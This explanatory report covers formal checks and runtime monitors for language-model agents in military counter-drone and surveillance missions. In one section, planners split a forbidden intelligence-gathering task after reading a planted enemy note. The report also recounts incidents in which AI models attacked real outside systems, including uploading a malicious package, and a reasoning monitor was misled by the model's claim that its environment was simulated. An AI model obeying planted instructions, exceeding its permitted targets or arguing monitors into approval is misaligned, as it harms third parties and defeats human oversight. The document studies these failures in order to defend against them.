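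People have trouble spotting errors in rules they wrote themselves. Kekatos and colleagues first tested their monitor on hand-written missions, and it blocked no legitimate ones. They then generated random variations, and the monitor blocked all 33 legitimate requests to open a permitted channel because two rules looked up the same permission under different names. The hand-written tests had not revealed this fault, which caused false alarms but no missed violations.

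A formal specification can keep improving after accidents, because each new rule applies to every later plan, whereas a language model may ignore a new line in its prompt. This does not help the people harmed in the first accident, so staff should word rules so that an omission causes a refusal. For example, a rule could allow launches only over areas that staff have marked as clear. If they forget to mark an empty field, the check rejects a plan to launch over it. With a list of places to avoid, forgetting to include a school would let a plan to launch over it pass.

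### Defect 5: the mislabelled civil aircraft

In defect 5, the program is correct, but the observer reported T17, a light civil aircraft, as a drone. The quarantined model and the duty officer both rely on that report, so the interceptor launches.

A sound checker accepts the plan because the specification allows every step of this execution. The checker's model has no variable for what T17 really is, but staff could add one:

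```
AG( call_send_interceptor -> really_drone )
```

The result then depends on the contract for `classify`. An honest contract guarantees only that the answer is "drone", "aircraft" or "unclear". Under that contract, the solver finds a counterexample in which the answer is "drone" and `really_drone` is false. It finds a similar one for every plan that can launch, so the only plans that pass are those that never launch anything. Engineers could instead write a contract that treats the answer as correct:

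```
kind == "drone"  ->  really_drone
```

The correct plan now passes, but the civil aircraft is still shot down because the contract was false in this case. Adding the variable moved the error from the specification into the assumptions.

Even an accurate classifier can produce many such errors if drones are rare. Suppose 500 tracks enter the zone in a month, 10 of them drones and 490 civil aircraft, and the classifier is right 98 percent of the time for both. On average, it labels 9.8 drones correctly and mislabels 9.8 civil aircraft as drones. About half of the tracks labelled "drone" are then civil aircraft, however thoroughly the checker has examined the plans.

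A checker can still require a plan to look for evidence against the identification. Suppose the agent has a camera and a tool that queries the target's transponder, the device with which many aircraft identify themselves:

```
AG( call_send_interceptor -> camera == "drone" and transponder == "no reply" )
```

A plan that satisfies this rule never launches because of the report alone. The aircraft in defect 5 would survive if its transponder replied or the camera showed a cockpit, but not if it had no transponder and the camera's software made the same mistake as the observer. People make such mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

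### Facts, judgements and answers from models

Checking a plan's text cannot establish what T17 is or whether there are people below it, because these are facts about the world. The plan can only call tools that gather evidence about them, and a checker can only confirm that the plan makes those calls before it acts.

Intent is harder to observe, since a pilot who is lost may fly the same course as one who is attacking. Carrying ammunition under the medical emblem, as in the evacuation missions, is perfidy (a form of treachery) under the law of war only if it is done with a certain intent, which no monitor can establish. Kekatos and colleagues therefore had the monitor refuse the flight based only on what it could observe: the marking, the cargo and the crossing of the front line. This works when the observable conduct is already forbidden, but it does not help with T17, because entering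 the northern zone does not by itself justify shooting an aircraft down.

Some rules would remain hard to check even if every fact were available. Proportionality, a principle of the law of war, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. A formula might read:

```
expected_harm <= k * expected_advantage
```

Two officers with the same facts may disagree about all three quantities, and choosing a value for `k` in advance would predetermine a judgement that the law leaves to the commander at the time. A checker can instead require an assessment for this target, recorded within the last few minutes, and send the plan to a higher authority if the estimated harm exceeds a fixed ceiling. This verifies that somebody made the judgement, but not that it was good.

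When a plan relies on a model's answer, a checker also cannot predict which answer the model will give or when it will be wrong. A checker that considers all three possible answers from `classify` can show what the plan does after each one, and can even prove that no single wrong answer leads to a launch. The same limitation applies if a simpler program replaces the model. For example, Kekatos and colleagues searched cargo descriptions for a fixed list of words, and they acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the search by paraphrasing.

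### What changes after the check

A fact can change between the time a program checks it and the time the program relies on it. Programmers call this period the gap between time of check and time of use. The counter-drone plan reads the radar in line 1, then waits in line 6 for the officer's answer, which may take 30 seconds. A light aircraft flying at 60 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time.

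A new reading just before the launch removes most of this gap, and a safety margin at the zone's border can allow for some movement. But if the interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach its target, the aircraft moves another 900 metres, which may put it above a town. In that time, the pilot may also answer a radio call, or the officer may learn of a civil flight in the area.

A checker can require the plan to keep reading the radar and transponder after launch, and to call an `abort` tool if either shows a problem. This works for changes that somebody foresaw and a sensor can detect, as long as there is still time to turn the interceptor away.

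### Models told that real systems were simulated

A false assumption about the environment caused harm in 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find secret information on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In an earlier account in July, Anthropic attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the exercises.

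The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

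Anthropic first suggested that the models had simply mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same tool outputs without the preceding text. When researchers edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, the model stopped attacking only if the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model eventually recognised that its environment was real and stopped at once, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

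These models chose their actions one at a time, but a check on a whole plan would also have failed if it relied on the same false assumption. A checker that assumed the network contained only exercise machines could have produced a valid proof that the plan would harm no outside system, but the proof would have been worthless because the assumption was false. An interpreter running a fixed plan could not have detected the mistake either, unless the plan included a test for it.

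The best reply is that engineers can turn many assumptions of this kind into rules. None of the models' instructions specified which systems they were allowed to attack. A rule could have listed them:

```
AG( call_connect -> address in EXERCISE_MACHINES )
```

Enforcing this rule on every connection blocks the upload to PyPI, even if the internet is open, and an attack on a company with the right name at the wrong address. An air-defence exercise has a similar weakness if somebody connects the practice version of `send_interceptor` to a live launcher. The plan can check the launcher's mode before firing, but only if somebody thinks to include that check.

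### Four compliant vehicles and a broken mission rule

The failures so far each concerned one plan. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, July 2026) studies failures that arise only from the combined actions of several vehicles. In its simulation, three drones and a ground vehicle watch two sectors. They must stay out of a restricted zone and must not assemble a complete intelligence profile of a protected site, Facility X, without approval.

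One drone then retrieves a note, planted by the enemy, that says to divide the work of collecting information on Facility X among the available units. The language models that plan for the vehicles follow this instruction. One vehicle records the site's coordinates, another takes pictures, a third identifies communications equipment, and the fourth maps the access roads. Each sends at most 300 bytes, below its own limit of 500.

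Every vehicle complied with its own rules, but together they broke three mission rules. They collected all four parts of the forbidden profile. They sent 1,200 bytes, exceeding the 900-byte limit meant to keep radio emissions low. One drone entered a sensitive zone without prior authorisation. Monitors on the individual vehicles detected none of these violations, while a monitor for the whole mission detected all three and identified the vehicles responsible.

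The researchers then removed some of the evidence and compared a central monitor that ignores missing reports with one that numbers every report and runs its own clock, so it can detect gaps in the numbering and periods without reports. The table shows how many of the three violations each monitor detected, and how often it reported that a broken mission rule had been satisfied.

| Monitoring | No fault | One report lost | One vehicle jammed | False all-clears |
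|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Central, ignores gaps | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Central, tracks gaps | 3 | 2, and 1 "unknown" | 1, and 2 "unknown" | 0 |

When evidence is missing, the monitor that tracks gaps reports "unknown" instead of "no violation". A commander can then wait or send another vehicle to look.

The perfect scores follow largely from the experiment's design. Kekatos and colleagues wrote the mission rules and built the attack around them, and a monitor with data from only one vehicle cannot calculate a total across four. They describe the results as controlled experiments, not as a measure of accuracy in the field. The finding that the planners would split the task is less artificial. In a separate study of seven models, the strongest ones refused the instruction when it was stated openly but complied when the researchers reworded it or gave them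 one harmless-looking part at a time.

The experiment tested monitors that run during execution, but checking each plan separately beforehand would have the same weakness. If each vehicle's planner wrote a new plan after reading the note, a checker would receive four plans. Each plan would collect one permitted kind of information and send 300 bytes, so all four would pass.

To catch the violation in advance, the checker needs a shared record of what the approved plans may do. Static analysis can establish that each plan uses at most 300 bytes. Three plans could then use the whole 900-byte budget, so the checker rejects the fourth. The same record can show that the fourth plan would complete the forbidden profile. For counter-drone plans, it could show that two tracks from different radars may be the same drone, or that an interceptor would cross a friendly aircraft's route.

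A shared record must count actions on branches that may never run, so the checker rejects some harmless combinations. Every unit must use the record, including allies, and jamming may cut off a vehicle that needs approval. Giving each vehicle a fixed share, such as 225 bytes, avoids the need for communication, but one vehicle may run out while another has bytes to spare. The record must also go back far enough to cover all four parts of an attack, which means at least three hours if the attacker leaves an hour between parts. An attacker who spreads the parts across several missions can evade a record that is cleared for each mission.

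### What runtime monitors add and where they fail

A runtime monitor works with actual values, including messages from other vehicles, so it can detect when the aircraft has left the zone or the swarm has used up its budget. Speed is not a serious obstacle, since the mission monitor evaluated a simulated swarm of 1,000 vehicles in 1.2 milliseconds.

Enforcement can prevent missions from being completed. In 400 simulated evacuation cases, a planner completed every delivery without the monitor but 85 percent with it. It abandoned the other 60 because it could reach no permitted hospital. The rule itself causes this loss, which a commander may or may not accept when a casualty is urgent. A small test with a language model as planner produced 4.6 refusals per mission without an attack and 2.4 per mission with one.

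A monitor also depends on its sources. With defect 5, it receives the radar position, the label "drone" and the officer's release, and allows the launch. The time limit for detecting silence is a compromise between false warnings and delay. In the swarm simulation, a two-second limit produced about three false warnings per mission. A ten-second limit produced none, but detecting a jammed vehicle took about nine seconds.

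Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the cybersecurity incidents, its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another type, which examines written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. A launch monitor should therefore test positions, permissions and counts, and ignore the agent's explanation of why the launch is acceptable.

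### What an officer's release adds

The duty officer may have information that no tool provides. For example, a call to the nearest airfield could reveal that a flying student is overdue. The officer can also refuse a launch that satisfies every rule but makes no sense.

This helps only if the officer has other evidence, time to consider it and enough understanding of the system to doubt it. In defect 5 the officer has only the observer's report. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents are harder to supervise. Agents are opaque, change as they accumulate memory, and delegate work to one another. The operator therefore has a less accurate idea of what the system will do, less time to intervene and more to supervise. The paper concludes that having an operator present does not alone guarantee human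 oversight.

A check before execution can help the officer somewhat. It can reject a plan that requests a release without first collecting the camera image and the transponder's response, and it can require the plan to send both to the officer with the label. It cannot ensure that the officer looks at them, which has to be addressed through training and studied in experiments with people.

### Proving limits for the whole mission

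Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented methods for testing and evaluating military and other AI systems. They found that these methods rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. A test can cover only a sample of what a system may do, so testers have to bound the range of possible behaviour well enough for the sample to represent it. This is difficult when an agent selects its own sources, calls tools and remembers earlier tasks. Because the agent keeps adding to its memory after the test, the system in use a month later also differs slightly from the one that passed.

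They conclude that current evidence cannot support a broad claim such as "this system behaves acceptably", but that narrower claims may be possible once the methods mature. Two examples are that the system stays within a bounded mission envelope (a fixed set of limits on what it may do) and that executable constraints hold while it runs. For counter-drone work, the envelope could restrict the system to the northern zone, the hours of the watch and a maximum of four interceptors, and require a release before each launch.

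Limits of this kind are the best target for formal methods, because engineers can prove them once for every plan:

```
for every plan P:
    accepted(P)  ⇒  every execution of P stays within the envelope
```

The proof concerns the checker, the interpreter and the launch tool. It does not depend on the planner, so it stays valid when the Pentagon replaces one language model with another. Testers who can rely on the same limits can concentrate on what happens within them.

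The argument against relying on envelopes is that they permit many of the worst outcomes. In defect 5, the civil aircraft is in the northern zone during the watch and the officer has released one interceptor, so a launch at the aircraft would fall within the envelope. A tighter envelope would exclude more accidents but also more legitimate launches. The proof is still worth having because it limits the harm a bad plan can do, for example to four launches in one zone on one night. For the uncertainty that remains, Richard and colleagues propose that each piece of evidence have an expiry condition and each remaining risk have a named owner.

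### What US weapons policy requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic testing both during development and under operational conditions. These must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon:

- works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures;
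- completes engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend, and otherwise stops or asks the operator;
- is robust enough to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures.

Checks on each plan could help most with the requirement about time and area. A checker can reject plans that launch outside the zone or that have no branch for an expired release. The checker could also support the claim that the counter-drone system is only semi-autonomous, because it accepts no plan that launches without the officer. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need special approval from senior officials, but they must still meet the requirements for verification and testing.

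The checks cannot replace realistic tests. A proof about a plan does not show how the radar performs under jamming, how often the classifier mistakes a light aircraft for a drone, or what a tired officer does with the fortieth request of the night. The enemy would probably aim its countermeasures at the radar, the classifier and the officer.

It is also unclear how to treat a program that did not exist during testing. The directive requires the military services to test any changes after the first operational tests. If every new plan counted as a change, the services could not comply. It is more practical to treat the plan as an input, like a set of target coordinates, and to test the planner, checker, interpreter and tools together as the system. Records of accepted and rejected plans could then be used in the monitoring that the directive requires after fielding. A new planner would still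 be a change that needs testing, and for an autonomous weapon it could also require a new senior review if the algorithms differ so much that the system falls outside the earlier approval.

The directive does not cover much of the software discussed here, because it excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. Its requirements therefore do not apply to an agent that isolates computers or plans air sorties, or to an unarmed surveillance swarm.

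The policy is also under revision. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, Senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern about any revision that speeds up fielding by shortening testing and verification. He warned that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians.

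A Senate committee has approved text that would write the existing review process into law and specify criteria for verification and testing. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which staff could use to find rules missing from their specifications. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the text gives responsibility for realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds. In October, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's report in which officials acknowledged that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.
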